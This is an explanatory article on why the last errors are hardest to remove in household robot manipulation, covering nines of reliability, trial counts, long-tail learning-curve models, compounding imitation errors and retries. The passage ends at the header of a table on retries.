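# Why the last errors are the hardest to remove in robot manipulation

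## Error rates, nines and the argument in brief

Robot manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by contact, such as grasping a cup, folding a shirt, pouring water or inserting a plug. On factory lines, engineers decide in advance which part arrives and where it will lie. A home is an open world, a setting whose objects, layouts and events nobody has fixed or listed beforehand. Robots now often succeed at household tasks in demonstrations, but they still fail too often to be left alone in an unfamiliar kitchen.

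A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into movements, today usually a trained neural network. In imitation learning, engineers train the network to copy recorded human demonstrations, mostly made by controlling the robot from a distance (teleoperation). In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, with rewards for success, often in a simulator before it runs on a real robot. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that demonstrations have overtaken simulated practice, with 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 relying on them. A robot foundation model is a policy pretrained on broad data from many tasks and then often tuned to one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute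 pretrained such models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations.

In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes capability, being able to do a task, from reliability, doing it every time. Agia judges that today's most capable policies fall well short of human reliability. There is a long-running argument, framed in terms of "nines", about how much effort it takes to close that gap.

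### What counts as one error

The error rate is the share of attempts that fail. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. These differences matter when a robot makes many attempts. Suppose a household robot makes 1,000 attempts a day, counting every object it picks up or puts down. At 95% success, it fails 50 times a day, and someone has to find and fix each failure. At 99% it fails ten times, and at 99.9% once. Whether one failure a day is tolerable depends on the consequences, which are much worse for a dropped pan of hot oil than for a dropped sock.

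A robot's error rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Cartman, the robot that won the Amazon Robotics Challenge, spent 7.2 hours moving 17 items in and out of storage. According to *Cartman* (2017), 622 of its 863 grasps succeeded, an error rate of 28% per grasp. In that time it completed 37 tasks, with an average of six or seven failed grasps per task. The robot could try again, so a failed grasp delayed the task by some seconds but didn't end it. If tries were independent, two in a row would both fail about 8% of the time, though two tries at the same awkward object are hardly independent.

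The error rate also depends on whether partial credit counts. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy completed the whole task in 4 of 23 runs, an error rate of 83%. Yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, and failed 18 of them at the same step, lifting the pancake. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested a robot foundation model named π0.5 on 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks. It completed 29.7% of runs on simple tasks and 13.5% on complex ones, yet its average partial score was slightly higher on the complex tasks (0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.39), probably because a long task has more stages that earn credit. A run can also count as a full success despite errors. In one such run, the robot let go of a milk jug too early,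 missed the bin, and put an orange in the bin by mistake.

Success rates also depend on how people judge success. In Kress-Gazit et al., three coauthors watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the cup as it set it down. Two called the run a failure and one a success. For the task of turning a mug upright, the TRI LBM Team found that cutting real runs off at the simulator's time limit lowered their success rate to about the simulated level. The same team had a second group of people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, and the verdicts on success disagreed in 2.31% of cases. That hardly matters for policies that succeed half the time, but at 99.9% success, scoring errors at that rate would outnumber the robot's real failures by about 23 to 1. Simpler tasks may well be easier to judge, but a claim of 99.9% success requires much more accurate scoring than a claim of 90%.

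Before each run, the Toyota operators reset the scene to match an overlay image of the desired starting layout. This makes comparisons fair, but it also means that no run is affected by the mess from the one before. In a home, a spoon that the robot drops behind the stove is still missing when it starts its next task. For a robot that works unsupervised, it is often more useful to count interventions, the occasions on which a person has to help, reset or take over. The intervention rate can differ greatly from the error rate. Abuelsamen reports that AutoEval, a system that runs robot tests automatically, needed three interventions in about 850 episodes over 24 hours, or roughly one in 280, regardless of how many episodes succeeded.

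### The argument and its two versions

In its usual form the argument has four premises.

1. A robot that works alone in a home needs a very low error rate, perhaps one failure in a thousand attempts or fewer, because it makes many attempts and cannot undo some of its errors.
2. Once a policy copes with common situations, most of its remaining failures come from a long tail: the many situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of what a robot meets.
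3. More data or practice of the same kind mostly repeats the common situations, so the rare ones turn up slowly.
4. Training on one rare situation does little for the others.

The conclusion is that each further tenfold cut in the error rate costs more than the last.

Agia writes that the variety of everyday surroundings ensures that a deployed policy will eventually meet situations it gets wrong, regardless of the scale or diversity of its training data. This long-tail premise is a reason to think that the error rate never reaches zero, but not that progress slows down. The second conclusion also requires that little of what a policy learns from one rare case carries over to the next. The makers of robot foundation models hope to disprove this assumption by pretraining on hundreds of tasks, so that experience with one object will help with another.

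Not all failures belong to a tail of rare faults. The best of the three pancake policies failed 3 of its 18 runs, all at the lifting step, so one good fix there might remove most of the errors. The argument concerns the errors that remain after such fixes. A fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts will very probably not appear in a test of 18 runs.

People who invoke the nines also disagree about how much work each additional nine takes. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine". He recalled getting through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. He was speaking from memory about cars, and he said the road from demonstration to product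 is especially long where failure has serious consequences, which is true of only some housework.

Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, gives both versions in *The March of Nines*. He attributes the equal-work version to "workplace folklore" and reports that some technologists say each nine in some cases takes ten times the effort of the one before. He offers no data for either. He argues that nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of the same. In his example, raising a service's uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and new work habits. If robots are similar, the learning curve, which plots the error rate against the amount of training data or practice, should flatten out at an error floor. This floor is the error that remains however much data of the same kind engineers add.

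If the first nine takes one unit of work, reaching three nines takes three units in the equal-work version, where every nine takes the same work, and 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 units in the rising-work version, where each nine takes ten times as much as the last. A robot that works 90% of the time is therefore a third of the way to 99.9% in the first version and less than a hundredth of the way in the second.

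The two versions differ less when we measure the work per failure avoided. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first nine removes 900 failures, the second 90 and the third 9. Even if every nine takes equal work, the work per avoided failure rises tenfold at each step. In that sense, the last errors are the hardest to remove on either version. But the conclusion as stated, that each tenfold cut in failures takes more work than the one before, follows only from the version in which the work per nine rises, and Karpathy's remark does not support it.

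A learning curve could settle the matter, provided one is clear about what "work" means. Many such curves are tested against a power law, a relation in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor:

error rate = c × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of demonstrations or practice runs, and c and b are constants. A tenfold cut in the error then takes 10^(1/b) times as much data. That is ten times as much if b = 1, which matches the steeper figure Kelly reports, and a hundred times as much if b = 0.5. Each nine would take the same amount of additional data only if the error fell exponentially as data grew, which is a much more favourable curve.

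Data and effort are different, though. A company whose store of robot data grows tenfold every year could gain one nine a year even if its error rate follows a power law in data with b = 1. Its engineers might honestly describe that as the same amount of work for each nine. The equal-work and rising-work versions can therefore both be true of the same project, the first when work is measured in years and the second when it is measured in data.

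Patel raised an objection that applies beyond cars. He suggested that much of the time in self-driving went into developing robust perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, which today's pretrained models supply from the start. Karpathy, who like Patel offered no measurements, replied that he did not know how much the models really supply, because they are still fallible and have many gaps.

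### How many trials a low error rate needs

A low error rate is hard to reach and hard to demonstrate. Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a policy with a higher rate would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

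Fifty trials without a failure are thus compatible with an error rate of up to 6%, or 60 failures a day at 1,000 attempts a day. Supporting a claim of 99.9% success takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the claim takes about 4,700 trials.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures at 1,000 attempts a day | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
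|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100 a day | 30 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 50 a day | 60 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 a day | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 a day | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 in ten days | 30,000 |

Published tests use far fewer trials than the lower rows require. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of trials in robot manipulation at 10 to 60. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, only 70 state a trial count. Among those that give a count of real trials per condition, the median is 15 and the most common figure is 10. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 26%. The survey is a preprint by one independent researcher, who took the notes with the help of a language model. Individual counts may therefore be off, but they would have to be off by a factor of a hundred or more to affect the comparison here.

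Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a robot evaluation task write detailed success criteria before the test and that somebody else score it. They also recommend matching the starting layouts and mixing the competing policies within one session, so that the scorer does not know which policy is running. The TRI LBM Team followed much the same procedure, with 50 real runs and normally 200 simulated ones for every combination of task, policy and condition. Abuelsamen asks for about 100 real runs to estimate a single success rate to within ten percentage points, and 57 matched pairs of runs to distinguish two policies that differ by twenty points. Nobody has yet carried out that protocol, which requires 942 runs to compare two policies on three tasks, including tests on unfamiliar objects, or about 16 hours at a minute per run.

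Other researchers try to reduce the number of trials needed. Snyder and colleagues' method checks the evidence after every pair of runs and stops as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. It accepts graded scores in place of success or failure, and it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts reality. Abuelsamen puts the reduction in real trials at up to a quarter, and at zero where simulated and real results barely correlate. In one AutoEval comparison, a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and in 47 of 50 on the real arm.

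Most of this advice is for ranking policies, which is different from certifying that one policy rarely fails. The Toyota researchers deliberately made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. A rule that stops testing once one policy is ahead does not reduce the number of runs needed to show that a single policy fails less than once in a thousand. Graded scores might at least reveal near misses, but automation probably helps more. At AutoEval's pace, 3,000 runs would take three and a half days and 30,000 would take about five weeks.

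Even with many trials, the 3/n bound covers only the conditions that the trials sampled. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting layouts, with five runs each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. Twenty-five such runs provide much less information than 25 independent ones. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers retested one of the policies from layouts where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, and it failed all 8 new runs.

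The argument is about unfamiliar objects and homes, so n should be the number of objects or homes tested. Abuelsamen therefore calls for testing 93 different objects to estimate the success rate on unfamiliar ones to within ten percentage points. By the 3/n rule, showing that a robot fails badly in fewer than one home in a thousand would require testing it in about 3,000 homes without a bad failure.

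### How often people fail

The obvious comparison is with a person doing the same job, but that person's reliability is hard to quantify. Agia appeals to human-level reliability in his introduction but gives no rate. Abuelsamen proposes a protocol with seven kinds of measurement, none of which is a human baseline.

Households don't record how often people drop cups, but round figures are available for driving. Kelly puts human drivers at one injury collision per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million, or six and eight nines per mile, though he cites no source. The unit matters here too, since the same injury rate comes to five nines per ten-mile journey.

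One older experiment comes somewhat closer to manual work. In *Towards Assistive Robotic Pick and Place in Open World Environments* (2018), an expert operated a robot that had one attempt to pick up the right one of two objects lying side by side. In each set of 50 attempts, 7 grasps failed and 4 attempts took the wrong object when the expert chose the grasp, compared with 3 and 13 when software chose it. The expert was better at picking out the right object, but the difference in failed grasps could easily be due to chance.

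These error rates are for people using their judgement to control a robot's gripper. They are a poor guide to how often people err with bare hands, which can feel an object slip and tighten in time. People also correct most of their fumbles without anyone noticing. A fair human baseline would therefore need to count both how often a person fumbles and how often the fumble remains uncorrected at the end of the job. A robot could match people on one of these measures and fall far short on the other.

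## Why rare situations make each further reduction cost more

The argument's premises about the long tail concern how often situations occur, so a small calculation can show what they imply. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, did the simplest version of this calculation, for a program that memorises the right answer to every input it has seen. Applied to a robot, the model assumes that situations arrive one at a time and at random, that the robot learns all it needs to know about a situation from a single encounter, and that it fails only in situations it has never met. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason why errors fall as they do.

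### A model of rare cases

Rank all situations from the most to the least common, and let situation i occur with probability

p_i = A × i^(−s)

Here A is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s sets how quickly they fall. A smaller s gives rare situations a larger share of the total, but if the list of situations is endless, s has to be above 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. With s = 2, the most common situation makes up 61% of what the robot encounters, the second 15%, and the tenth 0.6%.

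The expected error after n experiences follows in four steps.

1. The robot fails on its next attempt if situation i comes up (probability p_i) and none of its n earlier experiences was situation i (probability (1 − p_i)^n). Adding over all situations gives error(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.
2. The factor (1 − p_i)^n is close to e^(−n × p_i). This is almost 0 when p_i is well above 1/n and almost 1 when p_i is well below it. So the robot has almost certainly met the situations more common than 1 in n, and has almost certainly missed the much rarer ones.
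3. The boundary lies where A × i^(−s) = 1/n, which is at rank (A × n)^(1/s). With s = 2, the robot needs four times as many experiences to double the number of situations it knows.
4. The remaining error is roughly the total probability of everything beyond that rank. The sum of i^(−s) beyond rank r is about r^(1−s)/(s − 1). Putting in the boundary rank makes the error proportional to n^(−(s−1)/s).

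The error therefore falls as n^(−b), with b = (s − 1)/s, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^(s/(s−1)) times as much data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same law for any learner that meets situations one by one. The approximate numbers of experiences below use the constant factor from its formula.

| s | b | Data per nine | Experiences for 90% | For 99% | For 99.9% |
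|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 32 times | 9 | 280 | 8,700 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 times | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times | 830 | 830,000 | 830 million |

The rise is steep because in this model the robot learns only when it fails. It learns from one experience in ten at 90% success, but from only one in a thousand at 99.9%. Each newly learned situation is also rarer than those before it, so learning it removes less of the remaining error.

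This table fits both the equal-work and rising-work versions of the argument. Along any row, each additional nine multiplies the data required by the same factor, so a company whose data grows exponentially would still gain nines at a steady pace. But the amount of new data needed for each nine also grows by about that factor. With s = 2, the first nine takes 48 experiences, the second about 4,700 more and the third about 475,000 more.

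However large s is, each additional nine multiplies the effort by more than ten, because b stays below 1. Hutter found that even if frequencies fall exponentially with rank, a much thinner tail than any in the table, the error still falls only in proportion to 1/n. So as long as the list of situations is endless and the robot has to wait for each one to occur, the tenfold effort per nine that Kelly reports as the steep version is close to the best case.

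Each nine takes exactly the same amount of experience if there are K situations and all are equally common. The error after n experiences is then (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K), and each nine takes 2.3 × K further experiences. With 1,000 situations, the first nine takes 2,300 experiences and so does the tenth. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. On this view, the same policy could need the same number of experiences for each nine in a warehouse, but more for each successive nine in a home.

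Novikov also warns against inferring the cause of a learning curve from its shape. Averaging over learners of different speeds produces a power law too, as does the mathematics of some training methods. A power law in measured robot learning curves would therefore be consistent with the rare-case explanation but would not prove it.

### Estimating how much a robot has not met

A robot's own log can be used to estimate the chance that its next situation is new, even though nobody can look up s for a particular home. By the Good–Turing estimate, that chance is about the number of situations seen exactly once, divided by n. This follows from the formula in step 1. The expected number of situations seen exactly once in n experiences is Σ n × p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives the expected error after n − 1 experiences.

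Suppose a robot has picked up objects 5,000 times in one flat. It has picked up 100 kinds of object, 50 of them only once, including a waffle iron, a trophy and a bicycle pump. The chance that the next object is a new kind is then about 50/5,000, or 1%. At 1,000 pick-ups a day, the robot would encounter about ten unfamiliar objects a day.

The same log gives a rough value for s. In the model, the number of kinds met grows as n^(1/s), so new kinds arrive at a rate equal to the number met so far divided by s × n. Setting this rate equal to the Good–Turing estimate implies that about 1/s of all kinds met should have been seen only once. In the flat, half were seen only once, so s is about 2, and cutting the 1% to 0.1% would take about 500,000 pick-ups.

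The estimate assumes that every pick-up is an independent draw from the same mix of objects, which isn't true in homes. A visiting child's toy may turn up a dozen times in one afternoon and never again. This is in effect a single encounter, but the toy isn't counted among the objects seen once, so the estimate comes out too low. The log also provides little information about the flat next door, where the rare objects are different.

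### From situations to skills

In the model, each situation must be learned separately, but a person who can pick up one mug can pick up most mugs. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out this transfer of skills. Hutter considers a simple form of it, in which situations fall into fixed groups and one example is enough for the whole group. The mathematics stays the same, with groups in place of situations. But he thinks it more plausible that a learner regroups situations as data comes in, which would change how fast the error falls.

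*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts skills instead of situations. It conjectures that a neural network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta", that the network learns the most useful pieces first, and that how often tasks require each piece follows a power law. The exponent is again (s − 1)/s, where s now describes the frequencies of skills. The model also doesn't assume that one encounter is enough to learn a skill. If every skill takes 100 examples, each nine needs 100 times as much data as in the table, but the ratio between one nine and the next stays the same.

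To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem out of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with s = 1.4, and trained small networks on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The networks learned each subtask abruptly once they had enough data, roughly in order of frequency, yet the average error over all subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law. This shows that the mechanism works on data built to suit it, but the evidence from real language models is more tentative. Most of the predictions that the team inspected improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each draws on several skills. Power-law frequencies of this kind, known as *Zipf's law*, also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports them for the board positions in Connect Four and Pentago games played by a self-taught program.

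A robot that generalises may cover thousands of rare situations with one skill, which lowers the error and could save an enormous amount of data. But if the skills also have a long tail, each additional nine of reliability still multiplies the data needed.

In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied how rare pieces affect learning when they combine according to general rules. They generated artificial data from a hierarchy of rules and made the rules at one level long-tailed, so that a few were common and many were rare. When a network had to classify a whole example, the error eventually fell with the rare-case exponent, after an initial phase whose length depended on the hierarchy. When they applied the theory to predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the hierarchy alone set the exponent,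 and the rare rules affected only the details of the curve. Manipulation resembles both cases, because a policy learns by predicting the next movement, but a household task succeeds or fails as a whole, and one misjudged object can spoil it.

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how robot policies handle rare tasks. They tuned one policy on a full set of 38 to 47 demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, and another on a long-tailed set with 46 demonstrations of the most common task and only 5 of the rarest. Average success on the seven rarer tasks fell from 43% with the full set to 15% with the long-tailed one. On the three common tasks, it fell from 74% to 54%. The long-tailed set was about a third as large as the full set, so the imbalance doesn't explain the whole drop.

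One of their results suggests that experience does carry over between tasks. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, yet success on it fell from 79% to 57% when the other tasks had fewer. Presumably the extra demonstrations of the other tasks had been helping the robot with this one.

Training the policy more often on its few rare demonstrations raised overall success only from 26.5% to 27.1% at best, probably because repeats add no variety. Zhu and colleagues then found that, on the rare tasks, the policy was about four times as likely to fail while approaching the object as the policy tuned on the full set, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards. So they took recorded approaches from common tasks, replaced the object with one from a rare task, and added the results to the training data. They report that this improved performance in simulation and on real robots.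 The fourth premise, that training on one situation does little for the others, is therefore too strong as a general rule, although here the engineers themselves had to find the part that the tasks shared.

### When rare situations are also dangerous

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety, warned against relying on a cycle of driving until something fails, fixing the cause and driving on. If surprises come from a heavy tail of rare events, each fix removes an event that would hardly ever have recurred, and the next surprise is a different one. The cycle may then never reach acceptable safety, however long it continues.

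His later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that a rare situation can consist entirely of familiar things. His example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Every element is ordinary, and the right action depends only on how they are combined. Kitchens have plenty of such combinations. Tea towels and hobs are common, but a towel lying on a lit burner is rare.

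The best reason to expect a very long tail is that the features of a situation can combine in so many ways. The post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that the number of corner cases grows exponentially with the number of ways situations can differ, and that patching one case doesn't help with the others. Just 20 yes-or-no features produce over a million combinations. But most of these make no difference to what the robot should do, so it may have far fewer than a million cases to learn.

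Koopman also objects to treating all errors alike. He compares severe crashes to the Powerball grand prize, the outcome people care about most but one that a sample of a million tickets would probably not include. An error rate counts a dropped sock and a dropped pan of hot oil equally. If the worst failures are also among the rarest, expected harm falls more slowly than the error rate, and a robot that makes a tenth as many errors may be much less than ten times as safe.

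### How often household objects turn up

The table depends heavily on s, so measurements of it would be valuable. The closest available are counts of objects in photographs and video.

In *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Greene (2013) analysed 3,499 photographs in which four people had labelled 48,167 objects. After cleaning, 617 different labels remained. A label's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to s of about 1, and 22.7% of the labels appeared only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about one in every 340 further objects would have a new label.

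These two findings don't fit a single power law. If frequency were inversely proportional to rank throughout the list, even the rarest label would have appeared about 11 times. Instead, 22.7% of labels appeared only once, which points to s above 4 among the rare labels and a much thinner tail than the common ones suggest. The tail is thin partly because Greene merged many specific names into general ones, and 288 small things that nobody could identify were all labelled "object". If each of those were its own kind, the chance of meeting something new would triple to 0.9%. Also, half of her scene types are outdoors.

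Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, used video of 87 mealtimes, recorded at home by head cameras on 14 infants. The ten most visible kinds of object each appeared, on average, in 83% of the mealtimes, compared with 45% for all 40 kinds studied in detail. But the researchers included only objects whose names children learn early, which excluded most of the rare ones.

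A robot has to handle actions as well as objects. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015) reports that the rarest 90% of actions in a set of photographs made up 27% of all occurrences. It also fits a slope of about −3 to the frequencies on logarithmic axes, but s can't be about 3 for the whole list, because the rarest 90% of a hundred actions would then make up less than 1% of occurrences. A share of 27% corresponds to s of about 1.3. If that value held down an endless tail, each additional nine would take over 20,000 times as much data.

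All these counts are skewed, and so is the data used to train robots. *EgoScale* (2026), which pretrains robot policies on video of people using their hands, found long tails in the objects, tasks and environments of its footage. But none of the counts measures the s that matters, because a robot may often see an object it rarely has to handle. The counts also depend on how finely one divides the cases. *EgoObjects* (2023) contains 14,400 individual objects in 368 categories. The tail has a few hundred entries if a policy that can lift one mug can lift them all, but many thousands if each mug's weight, handle and slipperiness matter. The relevant division separates success from failure, so it depends on the policy as well as the home.

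### Conditions under which the argument fails

A finite set of rare situations eventually runs out. Suppose a home contains 600 kinds of object, with frequencies inversely proportional to rank. In the model, 90% success takes about 1,700 encounters, 99% takes 7,300, 99.9% takes 14,700 and 99.99% takes 22,700. After the first nine of reliability, each additional nine takes a similar number of further encounters, between 5,600 and 8,000. Hutter saw the beginning of this effect in a text of 20,469 words, where the error eventually fell faster than the fitted power law because the text contained a limited number of different words. But homes keep acquiring new products, and there are far more combinations of objects than objects. A robot that only puts away crockery could plausibly run out of new situations, but a general household helper probably couldn't.

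Engineers can also train a robot on rare situations more often than they naturally occur. If they had a complete list of situations, ranked from most to least common, and taught the robot each one once in that order, n lessons would cover the n most common situations. The error would fall as n^(−(s−1)), so with s = 2 each extra nine of reliability would take ten times as many lessons, whereas random experience takes 100 times as much data. Novikov gives an example with four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of what a learner meets. Ten training examples drawn in those proportions leave an expected error of 6.8%, while the best mix of ten leaves 4.0%. With only five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation. That minimises the number of errors, but it would be a bad choice if the rarest situation were a dangerous one, such as the pan of oil.

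In an open world no such list exists, and a situation usually has to occur before anyone knows to teach it. But gathering experience can take people much less work than teaching. With s = 2, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 475,000 further experiences, but only about 860 new situations appear among them. If robots already at work supply the experiences, engineers need to collect demonstrations only for those 860. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would add about 8,600 more. The work still grows tenfold with each such step, but it starts out much smaller than if people had to demonstrate every experience.

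This plan requires each fix to work, and Koopman doubts that every fix does. He cites a school district's failed attempt to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that when a single network handles everything from camera to steering, engineers struggle to tell which training data will remove an unwanted behavior. Many robot policies have the same design.

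A robot can also avoid a failure by detecting that a situation is unfamiliar and getting help. Koopman thinks robotaxis will need remote human help for a long time. A household robot can stop more easily than a car in traffic, since it can often put the object down and wait. Unfamiliar situations then lead to interventions instead of errors, so the error rate can fall without the robot learning anything new. But Koopman points out that learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not trained on.

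All these exceptions make further nines easier to reach than the argument predicts, but an error floor makes any nines beyond it impossible. The rare-case model assumes that a robot never fails in a familiar situation. Novikov's version with forgetting drops this assumption. If each encounter with a situation makes the robot learn it with probability w when it is unlearned, and forget it with probability u when it is learned, success levels off at w/(w + u). With w = 0.99 and u = 0.01, that is 99%, and no amount of further experience adds a third nine. Hutter gets a floor from noise, where the same input can have different correct answers. A robot that relies on cameras alone has this problem with two identical opaque jugs, one full and one empty.

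A floor increases the experience needed well before the error rate reaches it. With s = 2 and a floor of 0.5%, reaching 99% success takes about 19,000 experiences, four times the figure in the table, because rare situations can now account for only half of the permitted errors. Reaching 99.9% requires lowering the floor itself, for example by adding a wrist sensor that can weigh the jug.

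## How errors add up over many steps, and what retrying can repair

A household job is a chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. Suppose clearing up after dinner takes 100 steps, counting every grasp, every placement and every door. At 99% success per step, the robot completes the job without a failure 37% of the time. That rises to 90% of the time at 99.9% per step, and to 99% at 99.99% per step.

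When errors are rare, a job of n steps has about n times the error rate of a single step. To be equally reliable, a 100-step job therefore needs two more nines per step than a one-step job. In the rare-case model with s = 2, where each nine takes 100 times as much data, those two nines take 10,000 times as much. But the gap is two nines at every level of reliability, so one more nine per step still adds one more nine for the job. The length of household jobs therefore explains why each step has to be so reliable, but it doesn't make each further nine harder to reach than the last.

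The formula can give a success rate that is too low or too high. If a robot fails at every step in one home out of a hundred and never fails elsewhere, its average success rate is 99% per step and also 99% per job. Steps also affect each other. For example, a mug gripped by the handle is hard to hang up by the handle. Agia therefore plans long tasks by choosing the sequence of actions with the highest estimated probability of succeeding as a whole.

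Two other assumptions in the formula matter more. It treats every failed step as final, so it underestimates how often a robot that can try again will succeed. It also assumes that a small error in one step doesn't make the next step harder, which overestimates the success of a policy that copies demonstrations.

### How copied behaviour drifts

Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings show little about how to recover from them. Suppose a robot reaches for a mug and its fingers end up a centimetre further left than in any demonstration. The wrist camera now shows a view that is missing from the training data, so the robot's next movement is likely to be worse and to produce a view even less like the training data.

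Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the policy's chance of choosing a wrong action in the states that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. If each bad step costs at most 1, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

ε × T²

The square comes from assuming the worst case, in which a first mistake at step t spoils every remaining step. Summing ε × (T − t + 1) over all steps gives about ε × T²/2. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is about five bad steps per run, compared with 0.1 if the policy recovered immediately after each mistake.

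The bound describes how much goes wrong during a task, not how often tasks fail. The chance of making any mistake is still at most ε × T, because the policy is on the expert's path until its first mistake. The amount that goes wrong after that grows with the square of T. Drift can still lower the success rate by turning a harmless slip, such as the centimetre at the mug, into a failed task.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon then proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes DAgger as repeating four steps.

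1. Let a mixture of the expert and the current policy control the machine, so that it also gets into states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the policy on the whole collection.

With this data, the extra error can grow in proportion to T instead of T². The guarantee requires an expert who can label any state the policy reaches, a policy that can learn to make few errors in those states, and mistakes that are easy to repair. If even the expert could not recover from a mistake, because the glass is already broken, the remaining steps fail and the extra error again grows in proportion to T². The first tests used a racing game, a Super Mario game and handwriting recognition, where a wrong action breaks nothing. On physical robots, including in some of the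 practice experiments, people usually take over and correct the movement instead of labelling individual states.

The ε in these results is the chance of a wrong choice, but a robot arm moves continuously, and its policy is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can add up faster in this case. The policy's error when it runs can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. If the policy's own reactions enlarged a deviation by 10% per step, an error of 0.1 millimetres would grow to 12 millimetres after 50 steps and to more than a metre after 100.

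The theorem describes the worst case for any method that learns only from expert data, however much data there is, provided the resulting policy is smooth, contains no randomness and reacts only to the current state. Much of current practice falls outside its scope. It does not cover policies that commit to several movements at a time (action chunking) or draw their movements from a learned distribution, as diffusion policies do, and Simchowitz and colleagues report experiments in which such policies do better. It also doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The theorem therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for today's robots, but it does show that a low error on recorded demonstrations is poor evidence of a low error rate in use.

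### What a retry can repair

A robot that notices a failed grasp can try again. How much retrying helps depends on the failure rate per try, the share of failures the robot notices, and the share that are irreversible. Suppose 10% of tries fail, the robot notices 90% of its failures, and 5% of failures are irreversible.

1. Out of 1,000 jobs, 100 fail on the first try. The robot misses 10 of these failures.
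2. Of the 90 it notices, 4.5 are irreversible, which leaves 85.5 jobs to retry.
3. One retry fails in 10% of those, or about 8.6 jobs. In total 10 + 4.5 + 8.6, or about 23 jobs, remain failed, an error rate of 2.3%.
4. With unlimited retries, the error rate falls to 1.45% / (1 − 0.0855), or about 1.6%.

The first retry does most of the work. After that, unnoticed and irreversible failures set the limit.

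| Failures per try | Share noticed | Share irreversible | Error after one retry | Error with unlimited retries |
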